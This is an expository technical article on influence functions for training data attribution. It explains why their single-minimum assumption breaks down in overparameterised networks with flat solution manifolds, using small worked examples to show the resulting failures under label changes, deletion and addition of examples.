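# How trained networks depend on their data when many solutions fit equally well

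## What does it mean to treat training as finding one minimum?

A neural network gets its behaviour from its training examples. Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that studies how much a given example contributed to that behaviour. Researchers usually make this question precise by asking what the model would have done if the example had been absent from training.

The most direct way to measure how a training example affects a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and comparing the two models. This is easy for one example and a small model, but testing every image in a dataset of 55,000 takes 55,000 training runs, and the method is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers therefore use a shortcut from calculus. They treat the trained model as the minimum of the training loss, which depends on the data, and compute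 how that minimum moves when one example is given slightly less weight.

The shortcut relies on the single-minimum view, the assumption that a dataset determines one set of trained weights that changes smoothly with the data. Large networks generally violate this assumption because many different weights fit the data equally well. Where it holds, the reasoning is sound and often very accurate.

### The influence function, step by step

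A model's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it; let w stand for the whole list. Each training example k has a per-example loss ℓₖ(w), a number that is small when a model with weights w does well on that example. The squared difference between the model's prediction and the right answer is a common choice. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σₖ ℓₖ(w)

Training is a search for weights that make L as small as possible. A setting of the weights that reaches the lowest value is a minimiser, written ŵ, and the set of all minimisers is the solution set. On the single-minimum view, this set has one member.

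The gradient ∇L(w) lists one slope per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. At the bottom of a valley every slope is zero, so ∇L(ŵ) = 0. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the slopes change, which is the curvature of the loss. H is a single number when there is only one weight, but with many weights the loss can curve steeply along one direction and gently along another. A direction with no curvature is called a flat direction.

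Now take example k out gradually, by reducing its weight in the loss by an amount ε:

L(w) − ε ℓₖ(w)

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss. At ε = 1/N example k has dropped out, and what remains is the loss on the smaller dataset, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum. Write w(ε) for the minimiser at each stage in between. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, start from this setup and ask how fast w(ε) moves as ε leaves zero. Because all slopes vanish at a minimum, w(ε) has to satisfy

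∇L(w(ε)) − ε ∇ℓₖ(w(ε)) = 0

There is usually no way to solve this for w(ε) outright. The implicit function theorem makes a solution unnecessary. Suppose an equation in w and ε has a solution at ε = 0, its left side is smooth, and the matrix of its derivatives with respect to w is invertible there. Then for every ε close enough to zero the equation has exactly one solution near the original one, and that solution varies smoothly with ε. In this case the matrix is the Hessian of L at ŵ. If it is invertible, w(ε) has a derivative, and one can differentiate the whole equation with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

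H w′(0) − ∇ℓₖ(ŵ) = 0, and therefore w′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(ŵ)

This is the influence function. The gradient ∇ℓₖ(ŵ) measures the pull of example k on the weights. At the minimum the pulls of all the examples cancel, so weakening one of them lets the weights drift. The inverse Hessian turns the pull into a distance: the weights move far along directions where the loss curves gently and barely at all where it curves steeply. To estimate the effect of full removal, follow the straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/N:

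weights without example k ≈ ŵ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(ŵ)

Few people care about individual weights. They care about some measurement m, meaning any number computed from a trained model, such as its loss on a test input. The chain rule carries the estimate over:

change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇m(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(ŵ)

The product multiplies the slope of m in each weight by the distance that weight moves, and adds up the results. If m is a test loss, a positive value means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helpful. Many papers increase the example's weight in the training loss instead of reducing it, which reverses the sign. A positive score then marks a harmful example, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains.

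As a small example of the formula, suppose a model with one weight, w, is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each number x is ½(w − x)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, 4. Its second derivative is 1, and the slope of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The predicted shift from removing the 10 is a quarter of −6, or −1.5, which puts the new mean at 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted shift has the right direction but is a quarter too small, because the exact path, w(ε) = (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε), is curved and the formula follows its tangent. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the predicted shift would be too small by one part in a thousand.

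### What has to be true for this to work

The derivation assumes that training ended at a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, and starts from that equation. If a developer stops training early, the gradient at the final weights is not zero, and some of the change from retraining is due to the additional training.

The Hessian H must be invertible, which means that the loss has no flat directions at ŵ. A common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction so that H⁻¹ exists, but this solves a somewhat different problem.

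ŵ must also be the unique global minimum. This assumption connects the calculus, which doesn't need it, with retraining. If the altered loss has only one minimum, any successful training run has to end there, wherever it started. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) suppose that the loss "has a single unique minimum and that the training algorithm successfully locates it". Van der Vaart's textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* makes the equivalent restriction in a parenthesis, limiting its general derivation to cases with a unique zero.

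The formula's accuracy also depends on how smooth the loss is. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the formula to a classifier whose loss has a kink, and the predicted effects were far too large. When they computed influence on a smoothed version of the loss, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

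Authors usually secure most of these conditions in one stroke by assuming convexity. A strictly convex loss is bowl-shaped and has at most one minimum. A strongly convex loss has curvature above some fixed positive amount everywhere, which makes the Hessian invertible as well. The convenience comes at a cost, because it blurs two properties that can come apart. (The appendix to Koh and Liang's paper runs them together, treating strict convexity as if it meant a Hessian with positive curvature in every direction.)

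A loss can have a unique minimum even when the influence function does not exist. For example, the loss w⁴ is strictly convex and has its only minimum at zero, but its second derivative there is also zero. Downweighting an example whose loss has slope 1 by a small amount ε moves the minimiser from zero to the cube root of ε/4. The influence function would be the derivative of this expression at ε = 0, which is infinite.

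The reverse also happens. The loss (w² − 1)²/8 is not convex and has two valleys, with minima at −1 and 1. Its second derivative is 1 at both. If we downweight an example whose loss is w by ε, the formula correctly gives each minimum a speed of 1 to the right. But the global minimiser jumps from near −1 to near 1 as ε rises through zero, while each valley's own minimum hardly moves.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, prove the general version without assuming convexity. If the original loss has a stationary point with an invertible Hessian, then the loss altered by a small amount ε has exactly one stationary point nearby, and the classical formula gives the rate at which that point moves as ε changes. If the original point was a strict local minimum, so is the new one for small enough ε. The starting point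 doesn't have to be stationary, since they can instead follow the point where the gradient keeps its initial value. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) similarly allows any local minimum as the base point when the loss is not convex.

Non-convexity is not itself the obstacle, because the local question is still well posed and has a valid local answer when the loss has several isolated minima. However, Schioppa and colleagues cannot guarantee that retraining will find the nearby minimum. A warm start, which continues from the trained weights, has a fair chance of finding it. A cold start, which returns to the original initial weights, may end at a different minimum.

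### A case where the view holds

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its usual loss is convex, though not always strongly so. Adding an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, adds the same amount of curvature in every direction. The regularised problem then has exactly one minimum, and the Hessian there is invertible, so all the assumptions hold.

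Bae and colleagues tested this on two standard medical datasets, Cancer and Diabetes, with a penalty strength of 0.01. They trained a model on all the data, then deleted one random training example and retrained, repeating this for 20 examples. They split the discrepancy between the influence estimate and cold-start retraining into five parts: the effects of the starting weights, damping, stopping before convergence, replacing a curve by its tangent, and solving for H⁻¹ only approximately. They measured each part as an average distance between model outputs on the training set, and all five were 0.000 on both datasets.

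Those zeros need careful interpretation, because deleting one random example from a well-constrained model may change it so little that an estimate of "no change" would also have scored near zero. The figure for the starting weights is more informative, since it means that cold and warm starts reached the same minimum, as they must if there is only one.

Koh and Liang's experiment is a harder test of the estimate itself. They trained a regularised logistic regression with 7,840 weights on 55,000 handwritten digits and picked a test image it misclassified. They then removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on that test image, one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal, with the other images left in. The predicted changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

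The theory behind such results relies on restrictive assumptions. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), earlier accuracy guarantees assume strong convexity over the whole space of possible weights. A weaker assumption requires good curvature only in a region containing both the original and the retrained weights, but using it requires already knowing that the two are close, which the estimate was meant to show.

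### From robust statistics to neural networks

The influence function is much older than deep learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated a statistical estimate as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative. This derivative, the influence function, measures how fast the estimate changes when a vanishingly small share of data at a point x is mixed in. For the mean, it equals x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. A single extreme value can therefore shift the mean by any amount, and statisticians distrust estimators with this property.

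Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, studied the effect of deleting actual observations. In least squares, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared errors, the exact effect of deleting observation k is the influence estimate divided by 1 − vₖ. The value vₖ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the observation's inputs become more unusual. Cook applied the idea to US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The formula fitted 1956 worst, but removing that year would have changed the fitted coefficients little. Removing 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, would have changed them most.

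Cook also noted that the expression fails when vₖ reaches 1, which can happen even in a regression small enough to do by hand. The remaining observations then no longer determine all the coefficients, so the fit without observation k has no unique minimum and its estimate is "essentially undefined".

The two traditions did not merge smoothly. Cook (1986) thought that for diagnostics based on reweighting cases, Hampel's influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help". The datasets also stayed small. A 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 observations and 10 coefficients. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store and even harder to invert.

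Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning by avoiding the need to form the Hessian H explicitly. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and iterative solvers can approximate H⁻¹ times a vector using only these products. The derivation has hardly changed since. *Under the Influence* (2026) still begins with leave-one-out retraining, writes the trained weights as the minimiser of the average loss, and sets the gradient to zero.

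Attribution is the most common use. In one case, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They deliberately removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such error, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the fitted weights did not expose the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

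When a developer is asked to remove a record, they can use the same formula to estimate the shift in the weights and add it, instead of retraining. The formula also helps developers choose how much each data source should count. Schioppa and colleagues let ε be a list of numbers rather than a single number, so one derivative covers a change in the proportions of a mixture of datasets.

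## What does the set of solutions of a large network look like?

The single-minimum view fails in large networks because the weights can change without raising the training loss. Fitting the training data exactly puts a limited number of conditions on the weights, and a large network usually has far more weights than conditions.

### Counting equations

Suppose a network has d weights and produces o numbers for each input, and we want it to fit N examples exactly. Every output on every example has to hit its target, which makes N·o equations in d unknowns. Each independent equation removes one dimension of freedom, just as one equation between three coordinates leaves a surface and two equations leave a curve. So the solution set should have dimension

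d − N·o

Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that solutions, if they exist, generally form a manifold of the dimension this count gives. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space from close up, as a circle looks like a line and a sphere looks like a plane. At each point, the tangent directions run along the set and the normal directions are perpendicular to it.

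The smallest interesting case is a model with two weights that predicts w₁w₂x. Give it one example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Fitting the example requires w₁w₂ = 1, which is one equation in two unknowns, so we expect a solution set of dimension 1. The solutions do form a curve, a hyperbola with two branches. At the solution (1, 1), the tangent direction raises one weight and lowers the other equally. Changing each weight by t in this direction changes the product only to 1 − t², so the Hessian has zero curvature along it. The normal direction raises both weights equally, and the curvature along it is 2.

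The same arithmetic applies to a small network with one input, three hidden units and one output, which has ten weights, counting biases. Four examples give four equations, leaving a six-dimensional solution set. Deleting one example removes an equation, so the set grows to seven dimensions and still contains every old solution.

To prove the theorem, Cooper collects the errors on all the examples into one function of the weights, so the solutions are the points where every error is zero. They form a manifold if the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of these errors, has full rank there. Full rank means that, to first order, none of the equations setting the errors to zero follows from the others. It fails only in exceptional cases, because an arbitrarily small change to the target values restores it. When the Jacobian has full rank, the Hessian of the loss at a solution has N·o positive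 eigenvalues and d − N·o zero eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions.

The theorem needs smooth activation functions and a loss that is a power of the error, and it allows the solution set to be empty. Cooper could guarantee solutions for a class of networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, which is very wide. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects solutions to appear at much smaller widths.

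*Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) gives a version of the count under a weaker assumption. If the Jacobian has the same rank r at all weights near the solution set, the set has dimension d − r. This formula suits real networks better because r can be much smaller than N·o.

### Where the freedom comes from

Some of the multiplicity doesn't depend on the data. If we swap two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Such permutations produce separate copies of a solution without creating flat directions. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) analyses networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, learning a target built from the same kind of unit. When the network and the target both have n units, the network has n! isolated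 global minima, one for each ordering, or 3,628,800 for ten units. Because these minima are isolated, the influence function's local answer still holds at each one.

With even one spare unit, however, two hidden units can split the contribution of one target unit in any proportion, so the global minima form a continuous manifold. Simsek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove that extra width joins the rearranged and duplicated copies of a solution into one connected set. Training also found these solutions in their experiments, where all 50 networks of width 10 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶ on data generated by a network of width 4.

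Other symmetries are continuous from the start. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves its contribution unchanged. The hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 is a simple example of this symmetry, since its points are (c, 1/c). *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add up the squares of their hidden units' inputs. With two units whose weights are a and b, the output depends on a² + b². Rotating the pair (a, b) doesn't change this sum, so every point on a circle of weights gives the same function.

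Permutations, rescalings and rotations preserve the network's output on every input. Many other weight changes preserve it only on the training data. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it are always multiplied by zero, so they can take any value. If a ReLU unit stays off for every training image, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Solutions that differ in these ways can behave differently on new inputs.

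### Are the flat directions the tangent directions?

The gradient is zero everywhere on the solution set, so it doesn't change as we move along the set. The Hessian therefore has no curvature in directions tangent to the set, which makes these directions flat. Other directions can also be flat. For example, the loss w⁴ from the previous section is flat at its minimum, but its solution set is a single point and has no tangent directions.

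The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out such cases. It requires that for some number μ > 0, and for all weights w near the solution set,

L(w) − L_min ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖² / (2μ)

where L_min is the lowest loss. In other words, wherever the loss is above its minimum, the slope must be steep enough to match. Along a direction with curvature c, the loss at distance t is ct²/2 and the slope is ct, so the inequality holds as long as μ is at most c. For w⁴ the slope fades too quickly near zero and no μ works.

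Polyak used the condition in 1963 to study gradient methods. Rebjock and Boumal show that if the loss has continuous second derivatives, the solution set is a manifold near any minimum where the condition holds. Its tangent directions are exactly the flat directions, and the curvature in every normal direction is at least μ. The converse also holds, with a constant that may be slightly smaller. Exact fitting with squared error satisfies the condition whenever the Jacobian has constant rank near the solutions.

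For the two-weight model, the squared slope is exactly 2(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss. On the hyperbola, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2, so the condition holds near the curve with any μ slightly under 2.

If the target is 0 instead of 1, the solutions of w₁w₂ = 0 are the two axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, the loss behaves as before. At (a, 0), for example, it is flat along the axis and has curvature a² across it. At the origin the whole Hessian is zero, so the loss has no curvature in any direction, but it still rises as t⁴/2 along the diagonal (t, t). The solution set has no single tangent line there, so it is not a manifold at the origin. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails, because w₁² + w₂² shrinks to zero as we approach the origin.

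This is the smallest instance of a general problem with factorised models, which multiply two weight matrices together. Rebjock and Boumal prove their guarantee only where the product has the highest rank that the factors allow. As a one-by-one matrix, the number 1 meets this condition because it has rank one, but 0 does not because it has rank zero.

Cooper's theorem shows that crossings are exceptional, and changing the target from 0 to 0.001 turns the cross back into a hyperbola. But at the points of this hyperbola nearest the origin, the curvature in the normal direction is only 0.002, so any formula that divides by it produces very large numbers. Adding weights can work better. If the prediction is w₁w₂ + w₃, the solutions for target 0 form a smooth surface with no crossing, because changing w₃ always changes the prediction.

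The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth enough. Rebjock and Boumal give an example of a loss that satisfies the condition and has continuous first derivatives, but not continuous second derivatives, and its minima form a cross. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks where units switch on or off, so the theorem applies only within regions where no unit switches on or off for any training example.

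*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds assumptions to the local condition so that the solution set is connected and bounded and keeps the same dimension as the training objective changes. These properties make it easier to follow the set when the data change, but the assumptions are demanding. They exclude saddle points and solution sets that extend to infinity. The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has both, and the solution set of any ReLU network that is free to rescale its units also extends to infinity.

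### How flat is a trained network?

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured flatness in networks small enough that the full Jacobian could be computed. They trained networks with three hidden layers of ReLU units on 60,000 handwritten digits, using squared error and no penalty on the weights, for up to 500 passes through the data. The networks in their most detailed comparison had 64 units per layer and 25,418 weights. The researchers then looked for weight changes that leave all ten outputs the same on a fixed set of 10,000 training images.

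That makes 100,000 equations for 25,418 weights, so d − N·o is negative. If the equations were independent, there would be no freedom left and no reason to expect an exact fit. Yet when the networks in three training runs became highly accurate, they had 3,221, 3,283 and 3,824 independent directions with no first-order effect on any output. The 100,000 equations amounted to only about 22,000 independent constraints. So d − N·o underestimates flatness, while d − r is correct by construction but requires measuring r.

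A direction with no first-order effect might still change the outputs after a finite step. To find directions that leave the outputs unchanged, Lanzillotta and Hofmann hold every ReLU unit in its current on or off state for each image. This makes the outputs a polynomial in the weight change, and linear algebra can find subspaces on which the polynomial stays constant. Along these subspaces, the real network's outputs can change only once some units switch. They use the term "flat ocean" for a convex region of weights around the trained ones where the outputs on the data stay constant or nearly constant.

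The constructed subspaces had 94.3% to 94.7% as many dimensions as the full set of first-order flat directions. Rescaling contributes another 192 directions, one per hidden unit, which mostly lie outside these subspaces because rescaling moves the weights along a curve rather than a straight line. Together, the subspaces and rescaling account for at least 98.8% of the flat directions. Symmetry therefore accounts for few of the flat directions, and most of the flatness depends on what the network does with its data.

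Much of the flatness comes from units that are rarely or never on. Only the images that activate a ReLU unit constrain its incoming weights. In networks with 128 units per layer, between 75 and 86 units of the third hidden layer were off for all 10,000 images by the end of training. This kind of flatness depends less on the particular images than one might expect. After the set was doubled with new images of digits, 93.8% to 99.0% of the flat directions within the hidden layers remained flat.

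The flat regions are also large. The researchers moved the weights in a straight line until the root-mean-square change in the outputs over the images exceeded 0.001. In the 64-unit network, the median distance to this threshold along the constructed directions was about 300 times the distance along random directions in weight space. The median describes typical directions, so some unsampled direction could cross the threshold much sooner.

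By the end of training, the constructed subspaces had 4,088 dimensions on average, equal to 16% of the number of weights. They contained more than 99.9999% of the Hessian's null space, measured as the average squared projection of its directions onto the subspace. A random subspace of the same size would have contained about 16%. So moving along the flat directions of these Hessians leads to other weights with almost the same outputs, unlike moving along the diagonal at the crossing of w₁w₂ = 0.

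The share of dimensions that count as flat depends on how small an eigenvalue must be to be treated as zero. The figure above uses a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴, which is close to the limit of the computer's precision. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, about 34% of the dimensions count as flat, and at 10⁻⁴ about 91% do. These larger groups include directions with weak but real curvature, and the outputs change sooner along the directions in the largest group. Anyone who treats flat and curved directions differently has to choose a cutoff somewhere in this range.

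The amount of flatness also varies a great deal between networks:

| Change to the network | Flat share of the second hidden layer's weights |
|---|---|
| Width from 32 to 256 units | 6.7% to 87.9% |
| Depth from two to five hidden layers, at width 128 | 79.9% to zero |

Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, left no clearly exact flat directions within a layer, although many nearly flat ones remained. On the same 1,000 images, networks trained on all 60,000 had larger flat subspaces than networks trained on those 1,000 alone, the opposite of what counting suggests. This is possible because training on more examples produces a different network, while adding examples to a fixed network can only remove flat directions.

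The count remains useful as a lower bound in larger models. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also studied a vision transformer, a much larger image classifier with 45 outputs. One of its layers has 2,362,368 weights. Ten thousand images impose at most 450,000 equations, so at least 1,912,368 directions within that layer have no first-order effect. They could construct only 3,072 directions that are exactly flat over a finite distance, and nobody has shown how far the rest extend.

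It is less clear why the loss is so flat around trained networks. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, rejects the explanation that networks have more weights than examples, because the large cluster of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues persists when examples far outnumber weights, and even in the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution. Permutations and rescalings of the weights don't explain it either. In one regression problem, the trained weights had no nontrivial symmetry of these kinds, but many of the Hessian's eigenvalues were still exactly repeated.

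Arjevani instead looks for a slightly altered setting in which the Hessian is exactly symmetric. For a three-layer network separating two clusters of points, removing the bias of the final layer is enough. The symmetry then forces a large null space and makes every nonzero eigenvalue occur twice. Restoring the bias splits two of these pairs but keeps the large null space. With k clusters, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero in the symmetric setting, for the family of minima that the analysis covers. The analysis is precise for small networks on artificial data, but its applications to transformers and convolutional networks are so far only sketches. Some of the small eigenvalues are positive rather than zero, so a cluster of eigenvalues near zero is not by itself evidence of a solution manifold.

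### Where the manifold picture stops applying

Everything so far assumes that the loss has a minimum. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With one weight w and one example, this loss can be log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it, so the solution set is empty. At w = 10 the loss and its second derivative are both about 0.000045, so the loss looks flat even though there is no minimum nearby. The same happens in any network that classifies every training example correctly and can scale up its outputs, because larger outputs always lower the loss further. A finite minimum can exist if the training labels conflict, for example when the same input appears with two different labels.

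A finite minimum also exists if the developer adds weight decay, the L2 penalty from the previous section. This removes some of the flatness. Adding (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the two-weight loss with target 1 replaces the hyperbola with two isolated minima, one with both weights at √(1 − λ) and one with both at −√(1 − λ). The formerly flat direction now has curvature 2λ. With λ = 0.01, that is 0.02, compared with 1.98 in the other direction. The Hessian is invertible again, but one of its curvatures depends entirely on the penalty. The fit is also no longer exact, since the product of the weights is now 0.99.

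Weight decay cannot remove a symmetry that preserves the size of the weights, because it penalizes all the symmetric solutions equally. This applies to permuted copies of a solution and to the rotated solutions in the quadratic networks of Bocchi and colleagues, which still form circles under weight decay.

Real training runs may also end before they reach the solution set. Even Lanzillotta and Hofmann's 128-unit digit networks misclassified between one and eight of their 60,000 training images after 500 passes. Developers usually stop training a large language model while its loss is still falling, often after using most of the training text only once. The loss still has a slope at the model's final weights, and the tangent and normal directions of a distant solution set describe places that training never reached.

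Some of the freedom also exists away from a minimum. Rescaling a ReLU unit preserves the function at any weights, and the flat-ocean construction can start from any point in weight space. However, the two kinds of flatness are no longer necessarily linked. A weight change that preserves every output still preserves the loss, but the Hessian can couple that direction to others, so the direction no longer has to lie in the Hessian's null space.

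## What goes wrong in the calculation when the minimum is not unique?

The influence function comes from solving the linear equation Hv = −g. The unknown v is the velocity of the trained weights as the training loss begins to change, and g is the gradient, at the trained weights, of the term added to the loss. Removing example k makes g equal to −∇ℓₖ(ŵ), which gives the formula from the first section.

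The equation has exactly one solution if the Hessian is invertible. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the Hessians of deep networks are not. When the Hessian is singular, the calculation can fail in quite different ways, depending on how the data change. A model with two weights is enough to show these failures.

### A model with two weights and one example

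The model has weights a and b and predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, so the training loss is

L(a, b) = ½(a + b − 2)²

The loss is zero whenever a + b = 2, so the solution set is a straight line. The gradient is (a + b − 2)·(1, 1), and all four entries of the Hessian are 1. The curvature is 2 in the direction (1, 1), which raises both weights equally, and 0 in the direction (1, −1), which runs along the solution set. This loss is convex and its Hessian is constant, so none of the problems below come from non-convexity or a curved solution set.

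Both entries of the gradient are equal, so gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b keeps its initial value. Training that starts from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 1. We will measure the prediction at input (1, 0), which is a. This prediction differs between solutions, although they all give the same prediction at input (1, 1).

### Changing the label: a line of answers

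Suppose the target rises from 2 to 2 + δ. At a solution, the gradient of the loss changes at the rate g = −(1, 1) as δ leaves zero, so the equation is Hv = (1, 1). Written out, it is v₁ + v₂ = 1, twice. For any number t, this is an answer:

v = (½, ½) + t·(1, −1)

The part (½, ½) is perpendicular to the solution set. The data determine it, because a + b must rise by δ for the model to keep fitting. The number t measures movement along the set, and the loss does not constrain it.

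Whether t matters depends on the measurement. The prediction at (1, 1) rises by δ whatever t is, but the prediction at (1, 0) changes by (½ + t)δ, which can be any number. In general, t has no effect if the measurement's gradient has no component along the flat direction.

The usual way to get a single answer is to use the pseudoinverse, written H†, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and gives the answer no component in the flat directions. Here it turns the curvature 2 into ½ and returns (½, ½), the shortest of the answers. *A Generalized Alternating Method for Bilevel Learning under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2023) writes the answers to such a singular system as the pseudoinverse answer plus any vector in the null space of H.

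For gradient descent on this model, t = 0 is correct, since raising the target adds δ/2 to each weight from any starting point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the same holds for all generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function. But if the learning rate for a is three times the rate for b, the weights move by (¾, ¼)δ instead. The new model fits just as well, but t is now ¼, so the answer depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

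For networks, the derivative can also depend on where training starts. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps shrink to zero. They proved that, under conditions discussed below, the pseudoinverse gives the exact derivative of the end point if the flow starts at a local minimum. If it starts elsewhere, the derivative can include movement along the solution set. The pseudoinverse therefore describes a warm start, in which training begins at an existing minimum, and a cold start may differ from it even to first order.

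### Deleting the example: an answer of zero

If we delete the example, the equation becomes Hv = 0, because every solution fits the example exactly and its gradient is therefore zero everywhere on the solution set. The pseudoinverse then gives v = 0, and so does damping, because any matrix times a zero gradient is zero. The same thing happens in any network that interpolates, meaning it fits every training example exactly. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove this for deletion methods based on loss gradients.

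Zero is right in one sense, because reducing the example's weight by ε leaves the loss (1 − ε)·½(a + b − 2)², which has the same line of minimisers for every ε below 1. Retraining from a warm start after fully deleting the example also leaves the parameters unchanged, because no loss remains.

A cold start gives a different result. Without the example there is nothing to train on, so the model keeps its initial weights:

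| Initial weights | Weights trained with the example | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction if the example is absent | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |

The same deletion can lower or raise the prediction, depending on the weights at which training starts. For initial weights (a₀, b₀), the deletion changes the prediction by (a₀ + b₀ − 2)/2, but the formula gives zero in every row.

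No formula that uses only the trained weights, the data and the loss can fix this. Training from (5, 5) ends at (1, 1), just as training from (0, 0) does. But deleting the example raises the prediction from 1 to 5 if training starts from (5, 5), and lowers it from 1 to 0 if training starts from (0, 0). The formula would give the same answer in both cases because the trained models are identical and no longer contain any information about where training started.

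The problem can arise even when some data are left. Suppose we give the model a third weight c, which multiplies a third input x₃, and add a second example with input (0, 0, 1). This example determines c but puts no condition on a and b, so all the numbers in the table stay the same.

If the second example is instead a copy of the first, deleting one copy changes nothing, whatever the starting point. The formula gives zero here too, so it gives the same score to a redundant example and to one that nothing else in the dataset can replace.

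### Adding an example: no answer

Next, keep the original example and add a new one with input (1, 0), target 0 and a small weight ε:

½(a + b − 2)² + ε·½a²

At the trained weights (1, 1), the gradient of the new example's loss is (1, 0). The equation Hv = (−1, 0) then has no solution, because it requires v₁ + v₂ to equal both −1 and 0. The gradient is the sum of ½(1, 1) and ½(1, −1). The training loss has curvature to balance the first part, but it is flat in the direction of the second, which points along the solution set.

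The exact minimiser shows why the derivative is missing. Only the weights (0, 2) fit both examples perfectly, so they are the only minimum for any positive ε, even one billionth. As soon as ε is positive, the minimiser jumps to (0, 2) from wherever the model was on the line. If ε is slightly negative, there is no minimum, because the loss falls without limit as a grows along the line.

*Beyond backpropagation* (2022) gives a related example, a function that has one stationary point when a parameter is on one side of a certain value and three when it is on the other. No single smooth function of the parameter can track the solution through such a branching point.

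Damping does produce an answer. With a damping constant γ, the equation (H + γI)v = (−1, 0) has the solution

v₁ = −(1 + γ) / (γ(2 + γ))

which is close to −1/(2γ) when γ is small. For ε = 0.001, the predicted change in a is εv₁:

| Damping γ | Predicted change in a |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | −0.050 |
| 0.001 | −0.500 |
| 0.0001 | −5.000 |

The exact change is −1. Depending on γ, the estimate can be nearly any negative number, and it does not approach a limit as the damping shrinks. The pseudoinverse's error is harder to notice because the pseudoinverse discards the part of the gradient that causes this problem. It returns (−¼, −¼), so a falls by 0.00025. It also predicts that b will fall, but the exact minimiser moves b up from 1 to 2.

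In *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) use the influence function to study how a network's loss changes when one example is added to the training set. Network Hessians typically have flat directions, so the paper adds damping and later lets it go to zero. In that limit, the damped answer converges to the pseudoinverse answer if the new example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, but diverges if it has one, as here.

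Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the example's gradient lies in the span of the Hessian, so it has no component along flat directions. Without this assumption, they note, the response of a long training run diverges. The assumption always holds when an example is deleted from a linear model with squared error. The example's gradient lies along its input x, and the example contributes curvature along x while it is in the training set. A new example has not yet contributed any curvature, so its gradient can have a component along a flat direction.

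In a real network the Hessian may not be singular, because training stops slightly off the solution set. Suppose training the model w₁w₂x from the previous section, with input 1 and target 1, stops at (1.01, 1). The prediction is 1.01, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are about 2.03 and −0.01. The inverse exists, but it multiplies the part of a gradient along the nearly flat direction by about −100, which gives a very large answer with the wrong sign.

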